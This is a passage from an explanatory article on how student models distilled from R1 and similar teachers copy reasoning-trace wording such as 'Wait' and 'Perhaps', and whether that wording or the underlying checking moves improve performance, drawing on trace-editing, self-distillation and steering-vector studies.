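The habit partly returned when the situation changed. The rate rose from 0.27 to 0.66 when the student was prompted to consider alternatives, and reached 4.9 when it was told in a second message that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. However, the list of phrases includes "revised" and "the above is incorrect", and asking the student to find its mistake is likely to elicit that wording. Aneesh and colleagues have not yet checked the list against human judgements of real backtracking, and they use it only to compare conditions. The extra phrases did not make the answers more accurate.

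### Counting moves

A student could pick up R1's characteristic words but organise its reasoning differently. To study this organisation, researchers label each step of a trace by its function and count how often each kind of step follows another.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had R1-0528, a later version of R1, and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only the traces that reached the correct answer and trained separate copies of four models on each teacher's traces, using the same settings. DeepSeek-V3.2 then labelled the steps. Its labels included "propose" for switching to an alternative line of reasoning, "deduce" for continuing the current one, and "verify" and "backtrack" for dealing with doubt.

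| Teacher | Propose | Deduce | Verify and backtrack (by subtraction) | Chance that a proposal follows a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 33.3% | 62.0% | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5% | 74.6% | 2.9% | 0.34 |

Verifying and backtracking make up only a small part of either teacher's traces, in spite of R1's reputation for second thoughts. R1 differs from gpt-oss mainly in how often it floats another idea. If *p* is the chance that a proposal follows a proposal, and each step depends only on the one before it, the average run of proposals has length

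$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is about 2.1 for R1 and 1.5 for gpt-oss. R1 tends to put forward two ideas in a row before working on either.

Students picked up the same tendency. On AIME 2024 problems, the copy of Qwen3-8B trained on R1 had a 12% higher probability of following one proposal with another than the copy trained on gpt-oss. Li and colleagues do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, so it is unclear how much of the teachers' difference the students copied. The teachers are 19 points apart, so 12 points would be nearly two-thirds of the gap. R1's probability is 56% higher than gpt-oss's in relative terms, and a 12% relative increase would be about a fifth of that. Under both readings, the students differ in the same direction as their teachers. The students had the same starting model and the same problems, so the teachers' text is the likely cause.

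The same study measured how hard each teacher's style is to learn. After training, the average loss per token was between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1's traces and about 0.6 on those of gpt-oss. Roughly three-quarters of the tokens in R1's traces had a loss below 0.1, meaning the student gave them a probability above 90%. Most of the remaining loss fell on words that open a new step. For R1 these included "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably". Training cut their average loss from 3.54 to 1.53, which corresponds to a rise in typical probability from about 3% to 22%. The invented "Wait" example earlier illustrated the same effect. The student still can't predict exactly when its teacher will write "Perhaps", probably because the teacher could often have continued with or without it.

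"Wait" and "Actually" are among the hard words for gpt-oss too, alongside "Thus" and "yields". Both teachers evidently use "Wait", so the style of a model's traces depends on how often it uses such words as well as which ones it uses.

### Resemblance without copying, and failure on easy problems

The pattern of moves is weaker evidence of copying when there is no second teacher for comparison. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) compared R1 with three of its official students on 748 mathematics problems from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The control was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model that had learned by reinforcement learning instead of from R1.

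Their method splits each trace at blank lines and has a language model label each piece, for example as "calculation" or "verification". It then records how often each kind of step is followed by each other kind in each model's traces. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a model's proportions and R1's, where 1 means they are identical.

| Problems | Llama 70B student | Qwen 32B student | Qwen 14B student | QwQ-32B |
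|---|---|---|---|---|
| College | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.956 |
| High school | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Elementary | 0.829 | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.956 |

On high-school problems, QwQ is as close to R1 as R1's students are (last column), although it is not one of them. Reasoning models working on the same algebra may well set up the problem, calculate and check in a similar order, whoever trained them. A student's similarity to its teacher is good evidence of copying only if a comparable model without that teacher is less similar. Hu and colleagues meet this condition by comparing with zero-RL models, and Li and colleagues meet it by using two teachers.

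Matos and colleagues also leave out transitions between steps of the same kind. If R1 makes several proposals in a row, their measure doesn't count the transitions between them, so it could miss the habit that distinguishes R1 from gpt-oss.

On elementary problems, the students' reasoning diverges from R1's, while QwQ's stays close to it. The students spent about 20% fewer tokens on verification than R1. Matos and colleagues see this as a kind of overfitting, in which students learn an elaborate way of solving hard problems and fail to adapt it to simple ones. They suggest that reinforcement learning produces a more robust reasoning style.

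The records of R1's training allow another explanation. Matos and colleagues compare the students with the finished R1, but the students learned from data that predates its final stage of training. If that data contained many brief traces for easy problems, like DeepSeek's short examples for simple sums, the students may have copied them accurately, and R1's own traces may have changed afterward. Testing this would require the unreleased training data.

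Compression is a less likely cause. The researchers ran the two Qwen students in compressed form to save memory, but they ran QwQ in the same form as the 32B student. The Llama student, which ran on a commercial service, also diverged almost as much. The labels seem sound. On 150 steps, the labelling model and one author reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.836, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

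Counting moves would be harder with coding agents such as SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These agents alternate remarks with commands to a computer, and their next move depends on what the computer returns, so a student and teacher that begin alike can soon face different situations. A fair comparison would give both models the same preceding text and look at what each writes next.

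### Tracing sentences to a model

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, make this kind of comparison for mathematics and science problems. Their method, provenance tracing, works out whether each sentence in a student's response is more typical of the teacher or of the student before distillation. It has four steps:

1. The distilled student answers a question that was not in its training data. Software splits the response into sentences and treats each special marker as a sentence of its own.
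2. The researchers feed the response to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The models write nothing new. Each one supplies the probability it would have given to every token, given all the text before it.
3. For each model, the researchers combine the probabilities of a sentence's tokens into one score.
4. They compare the three scores and put the sentence in one of four classes.

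The score for a sentence of *n* tokens under model *M* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$s_M = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_M(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

Averaging in this way keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens.

The classification uses two thresholds, α and β. If all three scores lie within α of one another, the sentence is Shared. If not, it is a Teacher sentence when the teacher's score exceeds the original student's by more than β, and a Student sentence when the original student's score exceeds the teacher's by more than β. The remaining sentences are Boosted, meaning that the teacher and the original student gave them about the same probability and distillation changed the student's, usually upwards. Liu and colleagues set α at 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible. They chose β from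 values between 0.1 and 0.2, using whichever separated the classes best.

Suppose a distilled student is working on the robe problem and writes "Wait, let me check." Leaving punctuation aside, the sentence has four tokens. These invented probabilities show how the scores come out:

| Model | "Wait" | "let" | "me" | "check" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
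| Original student | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Distilled student | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The scores are more than 0.1 apart, so the sentence is not Shared. The teacher's score exceeds the original student's by 0.43. With β at 0.15, this is a Teacher sentence. Other sentences in the same response might come out as follows, again with invented scores:

| Sentence | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Class |
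|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So 2 + 1 = 3." | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | Shared |
| "Is that right?" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Boosted |
| "The total is 3 bolts." | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Student |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's official 7B student, to an 8B student of R1-0528, and to LIMO-v2, a 32B model trained on 800 examples from several teachers. Each model wrote 16 responses to every AIME 2024 problem and 8 to every GPQA Diamond question. On average, Teacher and Boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences at a given position, so the students had not gone back to their old way of writing on new problems.

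Teacher sentences were most common near the start, partly because the original student did not usually open a trace with the special marker. Liu and colleagues also found that many early sentences analyse the question and plan the work, a pattern they suspect comes from the teacher. That would fit R1, since DeepSeek wanted each trace to begin with an effort to understand the problem.

The Boosted class is the most relevant to the register reading. Liu and colleagues sorted sentences by whether they carried out a step, reflected on earlier work or changed direction. Boosted sentences contained more reflection and more changes of direction than Shared or Student sentences did. So the original students already assigned some self-questioning about the same probability as the teacher did, and distillation made it more frequent. This is consistent with students using a familiar register in a new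 situation, but also with their using a checking procedure they already had.

Teacher sentences, on the other hand, share more than the teacher's voice. In mathematics they consisted mainly of explicit operations, followed by checks of those operations. They were also more common in correct responses, but this correlation doesn't establish that they made the responses correct.

The method has trouble with exactly the kind of word that makes R1 recognisable. Imagine a sentence of 20 tokens in which the teacher and the original student differ only on the opening "Wait", at 0.20 and 0.001 as before. The 200-fold difference on that word shrinks to

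$$200^{1/20} \approx 1.3$$

in the score. If the teacher's score is 0.60, the original student's is 0.46, and the gap of 0.14 falls just short of the 0.15 threshold. The sentence counts as Boosted even though its first word came from the teacher. Provenance tracing may therefore underestimate how much of the voice students take from their teachers, especially in long sentences.

The rules can also err the other way, by labeling too many sentences Teacher. After about 4,000 tokens, they gave that label to nearly every sentence the 7B student wrote. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can only handle about 4,000 tokens of text, and the change did not occur in the two students whose starting models can handle more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student relies on its teacher's patterns beyond that point. That may be so, but the starting model would presumably give low probabilities to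 any sentence that far into a text, and the rules would then label almost all of them Teacher.

As a check, the researchers analyzed a student of R1 using gpt-oss-120b as the teacher instead of R1. Teacher sentences became the rarest class. The label evidently depends on which model taught the student, so the method might also help identify an unknown teacher.

### Copied phrases that no longer make sense

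The clearest case of a student copying words without the knowledge behind them comes from medicine. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) used DeepSeek's official 8B Llama student as the teacher, so R1's reasoning style was distilled a second time. They gave this teacher 18,388 case reports with the correct diagnoses, and it wrote a trace for each. In one trace, it referred to the diagnosis it had been given in the prompt: "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" (a muscle disease).

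The new student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained on these traces but was given only the case reports. In 33.9% of 2,000 new test cases, its output included a statement of what "the ground truth" was. These statements named the wrong disease 89.1% of the time, and the student usually gave the same wrong disease as its final diagnosis. Singh and colleagues trained a second student on the same traces after deleting the phrase and the diagnosis attached to it. That student produced the phrase in only 3 of 2,000 cases, so the first student almost certainly learned it from the traces.

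This weakens one argument for the persona reading. A sentence like "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" looks like a model's report about itself. So does "I think the ground truth is", but the student learned that sentence from a teacher that had access to the answer. A student's first-person remarks may therefore describe its teacher's situation better than its own, and they should be treated as signs of character only if the student's behaviour supports them.

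Both students also wrote longer responses than their teacher on the test cases. The teacher averaged 3,421 characters per response, the first student 4,098 and the second 3,753. The teacher was given the diagnoses when it wrote the training traces but not when it was tested, so the students may have been matching the length of those traces rather than exaggerating the teacher's style.

### Losing the trace

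A student can copy the style of a trace closely and still get its format wrong. In 16.4% of test responses, the chemistry student that Aneesh and colleagues distilled from Kimi K3 gave its answer without writing the marker that closes the trace, even though every training example included the marker. Software that relies on the marker would fail on those responses.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* deals with a more extreme case, in which later fine-tuning removes a reasoning model's traces. The ordinary training loss would produce this whenever the new examples go straight from question to answer. The chemistry student shows a milder form of the same process. It kept a trace because its new examples had one, but it lost nearly all of its self-talk.

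This kind of loss is easy to explain if the voice is a register that a model can learn from some examples and replace after training on others. A defender of the persona reading could answer that a character may survive in a model that no longer thinks aloud. Counting words and moves can't settle that question when the model's trace is empty.

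## Training experiments that separate wording from reasoning

Students copy their teachers' phrasing, but word counts can't show whether the phrasing helps them solve problems. Several groups have therefore edited reasoning traces before training students on them, then compared the students' scores. Some added R1's mannerisms to an ordinary model's traces, others removed them from traces that had them, and one group replaced the teacher's phrasing with the student's own.

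An edit to a reasoning trace can change its words, its moves or the order of its moves. On the robe problem, R1 writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" and goes back to see whether half of 2 is 1. "Wait" is a word, while the check is a move and would be the same move without the "Wait". An example of order is a sum, then its result, then a check. If the voice is only a register, removing the words should not lower scores much. If traces work as a procedure, scores should fall when moves are missing or out of order. Most of the experiments change at least two of these at once, which is the main reason researchers still disagree about the results.

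### Adding the style to an ordinary model's traces

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested whether a model without reasoning training could write useful traces when told to sound like R1. They collected the traces for one training set, SmolTraces, from R1 itself. For the other, SmolTraces-HardCoded, they prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI chat model, to frame the problem, explore, verify and then combine the results. They also told it to mark each change of stage with a phrase such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" or "What if".

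Both sets drew on the same pool of questions in mathematics, science, logic and programming. Each contained 18,242 traces, all of which reached the correct answer. R1's traces averaged 2,521 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 2,101. Two more sets served as controls. One kept GPT-4o's traces but gave each a wrong final answer, and the other had questions and answers without traces.

| Training data | Llama 3B, MATH-500 | Ministral 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen 32B, MATH-500 | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 |
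|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
| Answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o's styled traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o's styled traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 46.7 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 53.3 |

In every column, GPT-4o's imitations produced over half the improvement that R1's traces did, and in three of the four they produced over 80% of it. The 32B student also solved 46.7% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o, its teacher, solved only 16.7% with the same prompt. The student could hardly have learned from GPT-4o how to solve problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve, so the traces probably drew out an ability it already had.

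This doesn't show that the wording of the traces caused the gain. The prompt also told GPT-4o to test its intermediate results and to backtrack as much as possible, and Lippmann and Yang count backtracking and length as part of style. Their tally of marker phrases is also broad enough to include summing-up phrases like "Therefore", which make up most of the phrases it finds in R1's traces. They also didn't train a student on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions, so some of the gain could have come from training on correct working in any style.

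For the set with wrong answers, Lippmann and Yang replaced only the final answer with a similar-looking false one, such as 9.11 for 9.9. Students trained on this set still beat the untrained models on every test. This is weaker evidence for style than it seems because, as they acknowledge, the working above the answer stayed correct, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of wrong reasoning. The swap also reduced the 32B student's gain on AIME from 30 points to 10, perhaps because the student learned to finish with a number that its own working contradicted.

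### Wrong, irrelevant and shuffled steps

Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025), in a paper whose title ends "structure, not content, is what matters!", trained students on reasoning traces they had deliberately damaged. The students' performance fell little when the traces ended in wrong answers or lacked the usual keywords of reflection. Disturbing the structure of the traces did far more harm. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this result, lists shuffling steps, deleting them and inserting irrelevant ones among the disturbances.

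A language model can only use results already in the text, so training on shuffled traces teaches it to write conclusions before their premises. "Structure" here is closer to logic than to tone. The finding that removing keywords does no harm is more relevant to voice, and it is evidence against the strict claim that traces work because of particular words.

The finding that wrong answers do little harm seems to conflict with Lippmann and Yang's result. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, students trained only on flawed traces also did nearly as well as others. The results may differ because a wrong answer that follows from the working above it does less harm than one that someone has pasted on at the end.

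Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces that recorded the steps of a search algorithm. Models trained on traces unrelated to the mazes they were paired with did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes generalised better. This counts against the idea that a trace helps because its steps are valid. But the traces were lists of formal operations without pronouns or hedges, and the models had never learned any other language, so the result is hard to apply to models distilled from R1.

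### Rewriting R1's traces as plain prose

Ding and colleagues wanted traces that people could read but competitors could not usefully train on. In their method, PART, GPT-4o rewrites each trace in two steps:

1. It removes self-talk. "Okay, let me try to figure out this problem" disappears, and "we have a set" becomes "The problem involves a set".
2. It moves the main intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that leads to them.

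The questions, final answers and training settings stayed the same. The first five rows of the table use about 17,000 traces, and the last uses about 114,000. A small model trained on GPT-4o's rewrites reworded the traces in the larger set.

| Student | AIME 2024, original traces | AIME 2024, rewritten traces | Change in average over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.00 | 8.75 | −6.51 |
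| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.71 | 22.08 | −7.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.04 | 12.29 | −10.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.75 | 25.83 | −11.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.17 | 46.88 | −6.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, larger set | 46.67 | 28.54 | −12.46 |

Every student did worse, but Ding and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two steps, so the drop from removing self-talk alone is unknown. The reordering could plausibly account for most of the damage. On the robe problem, the student would have to write that the total is 3 bolts before halving 2. Ding and colleagues likewise argue that a model struggles to state a conclusion before writing out the steps, because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

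Their case for the first step rests on how training adjusts a model. If the model gives the teacher's actual next token a probability $p_y$, and gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_i$, the squared size of the correction to its output scores is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

If the student assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.1% and the rest to one other token, the formula gives about 2. For a digit that the student already predicts with 99% confidence, it gives 0.0002, which is 10,000 times smaller. Ding and colleagues found that "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed less probable than the average token throughout training, and inferred that removing such words disrupts learning.

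The formula shows that training focuses heavily on these words, but not that this focus improves the student's mathematics. If self-talk carries as little information as Ding and colleagues say, deleting it might even leave the student more capacity to learn the rest.

The rewriting also removed some checks. In a problem about clock hands, the original trace reads "But wait, let me verify this again to be sure". The rewritten trace reads "Verification is necessary to ensure accuracy" and then describes a formula, so it mentions a check without starting one. In other examples, the check loses only its opening "Wait". In a survey, 31 respondents rated the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals in most comparisons. But a reader can assume that a check was done, while a student model learns to carry out only the steps worked through in the trace.

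### Training models on their own confident traces

When a second model rewrites reasoning traces, it adds its own habits. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* by using self-distillation, or training a model on its own outputs. They studied epistemic markers, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" that signal doubt. They told each model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", then fine-tuned it on 800 of the resulting traces that still reached the correct answer.

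| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 32B student | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |
| R1's 7B student | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |

After training only on its own correct work, the 32B student solved 13 of the 30 problems, down from 24. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is "a substantive axis of reasoning capability."

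The size of that drop depends heavily on the sampling settings. An appendix to the paper reports that the 32B model scored 50.0%, 70.0% or 80.0% before retraining, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. The main comparison uses the highest score, but the appendix doesn't give the settings for the retrained model. Kim and colleagues tested another set of fine-tuned models with no randomness. If they did the same here, the matching baseline is 50.0%, and the retrained model solved two fewer problems than the original instead of eleven fewer.

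The three models without reasoning training also solved fewer problems after retraining, by two, four and two. Models of this kind corrected themselves in at most 35 of 4,800 responses, so their responses contained little doubt to remove. Chance or something else about the retraining probably lowered their scores, and it may have lowered the scores of R1's students too.

A model trained on its own ordinary traces would be a useful control, because it would show what retraining does by itself. A second paper from the same group, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), includes this control. The group trained two copies of R1's 7B student, each on 800 correct traces that the model had written itself. For one copy, the model had written the traces from the question alone, and for the other, it had written them with a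 full solution in its prompt.

| Test | Before | After ordinary traces | After solution-guided traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH-500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

Retraining alone did little harm, at least to this model. Training on the solution-guided traces did a great deal of harm. The evidence for this is much stronger than a single run through 30 problems, because scores fell on four tests.

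However, these traces differ from the ordinary ones in more than their markers. They average about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, and they lack wrong turns, rejected alternatives and real checks because the model that produced them was given the solution and had no need to search for one. A student that imitates them learns to write as though it already had the answer, as did the rare-disease student described earlier, whose output referred to a "ground truth" it had never been given.

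### Putting the hedges back

Kim and colleagues ran two further tests that examine the markers more directly. In the first, they tried to restore the missing doubt by prompting. They gave the model the solution but asked it to solve the problem from scratch in full detail and to include as much uncertainty as it could. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

| Prompt | Tokens per response | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
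|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Question and solution | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Question and solution, with uncertainty requested | 3,098 | 31.4 | 10.1 |

The request more than doubled the density of markers, bringing it over halfway back to the ordinary level. Kim and colleagues then used this prompt in a different form of self-distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and learns to match, token by token, the probabilities the same model would give if it could see the solution. The new prompt led to slightly higher AIME scores than the plain solution prompt, but most of the drop in scores remained.

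The student gained little from extra hedges written by a model that already had the solution. Such a model can write "perhaps" on request, but it has no real uncertainty to resolve. This result is some of the best evidence against the markers being valuable in themselves, although the traces were still far shorter than ordinary ones, so length could also explain the poor result.

In the second test, Kim and colleagues punished the markers during reinforcement learning. They started from the weighting described for R1, where $A$ is an attempt's weight. Wherever a token was one of ten markers, they replaced this weight with

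$$\tilde{A} = \min(A, -0.5)$$

In the earlier example, each successful attempt had a weight of +1.73. Under the new rule, the algebra in such an attempt would keep that weight, but each "Wait" would get −0.5. Training therefore discouraged the word even in successful attempts. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than in solution-guided self-distillation.

The penalty applies to specific words and leaves the examples unchanged, so it avoids most of the problems with the 800-trace experiments. But it can't separate a word from the reasoning that the word introduces. A model that stops writing "Wait" may also stop making the checks that used to follow.

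Losing the markers is not always harmful. Other researchers had found that solution-guided training on a chemistry dataset with only six types of question improved accuracy while producing shorter responses with fewer markers. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics when they limited training to 128 problems or fewer. The model quickly reached high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter, but did worse on competition problems it had not seen. They infer that expressing doubt is mostly redundant on familiar tasks and useful on unfamiliar ones. This fits the procedure reading well, because a model that has learned how to solve a problem has less to check.

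### Keeping the student's own manner

The experiments so far compare traces with and without the teacher's style. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, asked what happens when the student already has a style of its own. Their student was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that tends to open with "Okay, let's see", and their teacher was gpt-oss-120b, which writes more tersely. Their method, TESSY, has the two models write each trace together:

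1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, usually starting with a stock opening.
2. A small classifier finds where the text turns from connecting phrases to actual problem-solving, and software deletes everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues from there for up to 20 tokens, and a second classifier cuts its text where the connecting phrases begin again.
4. The models alternate in this way until the trace is finished. The student then writes the answer.

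Huang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on differently written responses to the same 80,000 programming questions. LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench are programming tests.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.35 | 18.75 | 76.67 |
| gpt-oss alone | 22.10 | 8.73 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3-8B alone, shown the teacher's answer | 19.26 | 14.22 | 71.98 |
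| Both models, with TESSY | 36.69 | 25.43 | 80.42 |

Training on a much stronger teacher's traces made the student worse at programming, but the same teacher's traces made it considerably better when they used the student's own connecting phrases. Traces the student wrote while seeing the teacher's answer also lowered its scores, as in the work by Kim and colleagues, so the student's own style was not enough by itself.

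Huang and colleagues classify words such as "wait" and "but" as irrelevant to the task, and attribute the harm to a clash of styles. Their own example suggests that such phrases also steer the reasoning. The student writes "Alternatively, here's an idea:" and the teacher supplies the idea, so the student has chosen to try a different approach. Li and colleagues had found that the words their students predicted worst were mostly those that open a new step, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". TESSY lets the student choose these words, and therefore much of the order of the reasoning. The gain may therefore come from traces whose sequence of steps the student can follow, as well as from a familiar tone.

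Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 barely changed after training on gpt-oss alone. A general clash of styles should have hurt mathematics too, unless the student adopted its teacher's style only when writing code. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text that differs from a model's earlier training data can make it forget some of what it learned from that data. This explanation is simpler than the one a supporter of the persona reading could give, that Qwen3-8B's existing character resisted the new style.

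### Whether the markers do any work

Ding et al. and Huang et al. think self-talk adds nothing to the content of the reasoning, while Kim et al. think it is part of how a model reasons. In Kim et al.'s account, a model may register internally that something is wrong, but this helps only once it has written the doubt down, because each new token depends on the text so far. This is somewhat overstated, because a model also draws on internal states computed at earlier tokens, so an unwritten doubt can still have some effect.

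Their first paper includes a proof that even occasional doubts are enough for a model to settle on an answer. Let $H_0$ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer and $\eta$ the level at which it counts as settled. Suppose that a doubt occurs at each step with probability at least $\rho$, and that each doubt reduces the uncertainty by at least $\delta$. Then the expected number of steps is at most

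$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

With an initial uncertainty of 3 bits, a threshold of 0.5, a doubt at 1% of steps and a reduction of 0.1 bits per doubt, the model would need at most 2,500 steps on average. But the proof assumes that every doubt is informative while the answer is still uncertain, which the two sides disagree about, and that no step makes the model less certain. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

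The evidence on real doubts is mixed. Kim and colleagues collected cases in which a model started with a wrong approach, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In four reasoning models, between 22% and 35% of these corrections began with a doubt raised before any error was visible. Models without reasoning training produced almost none. However, in a separate sample of such doubts, GPT-5 judged the doubted reasoning to be wrong only about a quarter of the time. The robe problem, where R1 keeps confirming an obvious assumption, is more typical. The doubts can still be useful overall if an unnecessary check takes only a few dozen tokens and a missed error leads to a wrong answer.

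To test whether expressing doubt can cause a correction, Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts by two Qwen base models partway through. The model then continued, either directly or after an inserted sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." With an inserted doubt, around 15% of the failed attempts went on to reach a correct answer. Almost none did so without the inserted sentence when the cut came at 90% of the attempt's length. The sentence didn't indicate where the mistake was, so the model had to find it or work around it.

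This shows that expressing doubt can prompt a useful check. It doesn't show that doubt helps overall, because every attempt in the experiment had already failed and doubt could only help. Inserting the same sentences into correct attempts would show how many right answers they turn into wrong ones. A neutral sentence of similar length would also have been a useful control.

The particular word seems to matter little. In the same experiment, "Wait" did only slightly better than "Hmm". Kim and colleagues also prevented R1's 14B and 32B students from writing nine markers. Scores fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed the same doubts and checks in other words. "Wait, let me check" became "But hold on, let me", and "Alternatively" became "Another way to see this". Together with the small effect of removing keywords in Dacheng Li's experiments, this is good evidence that the familiar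 vocabulary is mostly replaceable.

Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kim and colleagues' retrained 7B model learned from traces a sixth as long as the ordinary ones, and fewer tokens mean less computation of every kind. But shorter traces need not be worse. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 models to match a copy of themselves that could see the solution, but added a second target of attending to the same parts of the earlier text as that copy. Compared with the usual method, this cut the text generated during training by 73.9% and raised the 8B model's average on four competitions from 49.45% to 55.42%. The use of markers also changed less. But the usual method had made responses longer, so part of the saving came from removing that excess.

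Difficulty can mislead in the opposite direction, by making hedging look harmful. On AIME 2024, R1's 1.5B student writes "Wait" 75% more often than the 14B student, and "Perhaps" 235% more often. All the models Kim and colleagues counted also use more markers on harder tests. Wrong answers will therefore tend to come with more hedging even if the hedging helps, much as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. Simply comparing right and wrong responses can't show whether hedging helps.

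The evidence that reasoning moves such as searching and checking matter is stronger than the evidence that wording does. Taking away a model's reason to search and check greatly reduced its performance on unfamiliar problems, and asking it to sound uncertain restored little of the loss. The benefit of learning such moves also depends on the student. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the 800 traces of the LIMO dataset, which contain an average of 77 instances of "Wait" each. Three Qwen models improved, one of them 2.6-fold, while others with similar starting scores got much worse. Before training, "Wait" and "Alternatively" were already fairly probable for the models that improved, at the points where the traces used them. This fits the procedure reading, under which only some students can use the checks, although a model for which "Wait" is improbable may also assign low probability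 to the rest of the trace.

The harm from shuffling steps suggests that order matters too, but that result is about a trace's logical sequence and would also hold for a textbook proof. None of these experiments is the test described earlier, which keeps the self-talk and removes only the checks. Ding and colleagues could come close to the opposite case by running the first step of their rewriting without the second, provided that the rewritten traces kept every check.

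## What changes inside a student model

Editing a student's training text shows how its scores change, but not what it has learned internally. Distillation might give the student new mechanisms for doubting and checking. Or the student might already represent something like doubt, and training might only teach it a new response to that doubt, such as writing "Wait". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers record the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, then alter those numbers and see how the model's text changes.

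### Directions and steering

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, in which some numbers go up, some go down and the rest stay the same.

To find a direction for backtracking, researchers collect passages $D_+$ in which a model backtracks and a set $D_-$ that represents its text in general. They run both sets through the model and subtract one average from the other:

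$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Here $a(p)$ stands for the activations on passage $p$. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which averaged (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) in the backtracking passages and (1.2, 0.5, 1.4) overall. The direction would be the difference, (0.8, 0, −0.4). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. A multiple of 2 would add (1.6, 0, −0.8) at every token, and a negative multiple would shift the activations in the opposite direction. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to its normal behavior once the steering stops.

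In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this with three of R1's official students. GPT-4o labelled the parts of 500 traces by function, and the researchers computed a direction for each function at every layer. They kept the directions from the layers where adding them would most change the model's next word, mostly in the middle of the network. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the students backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty direction worked the same way and partly overlapped with the backtracking direction.

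So a developer can turn hedging up or down without retraining the student. But one passage labelled "uncertainty" reads, in full, "Hmm, let's see," so a direction computed from such passages could represent either doubt about the mathematics or just a chatty tone.

### A backtracking direction in base Llama

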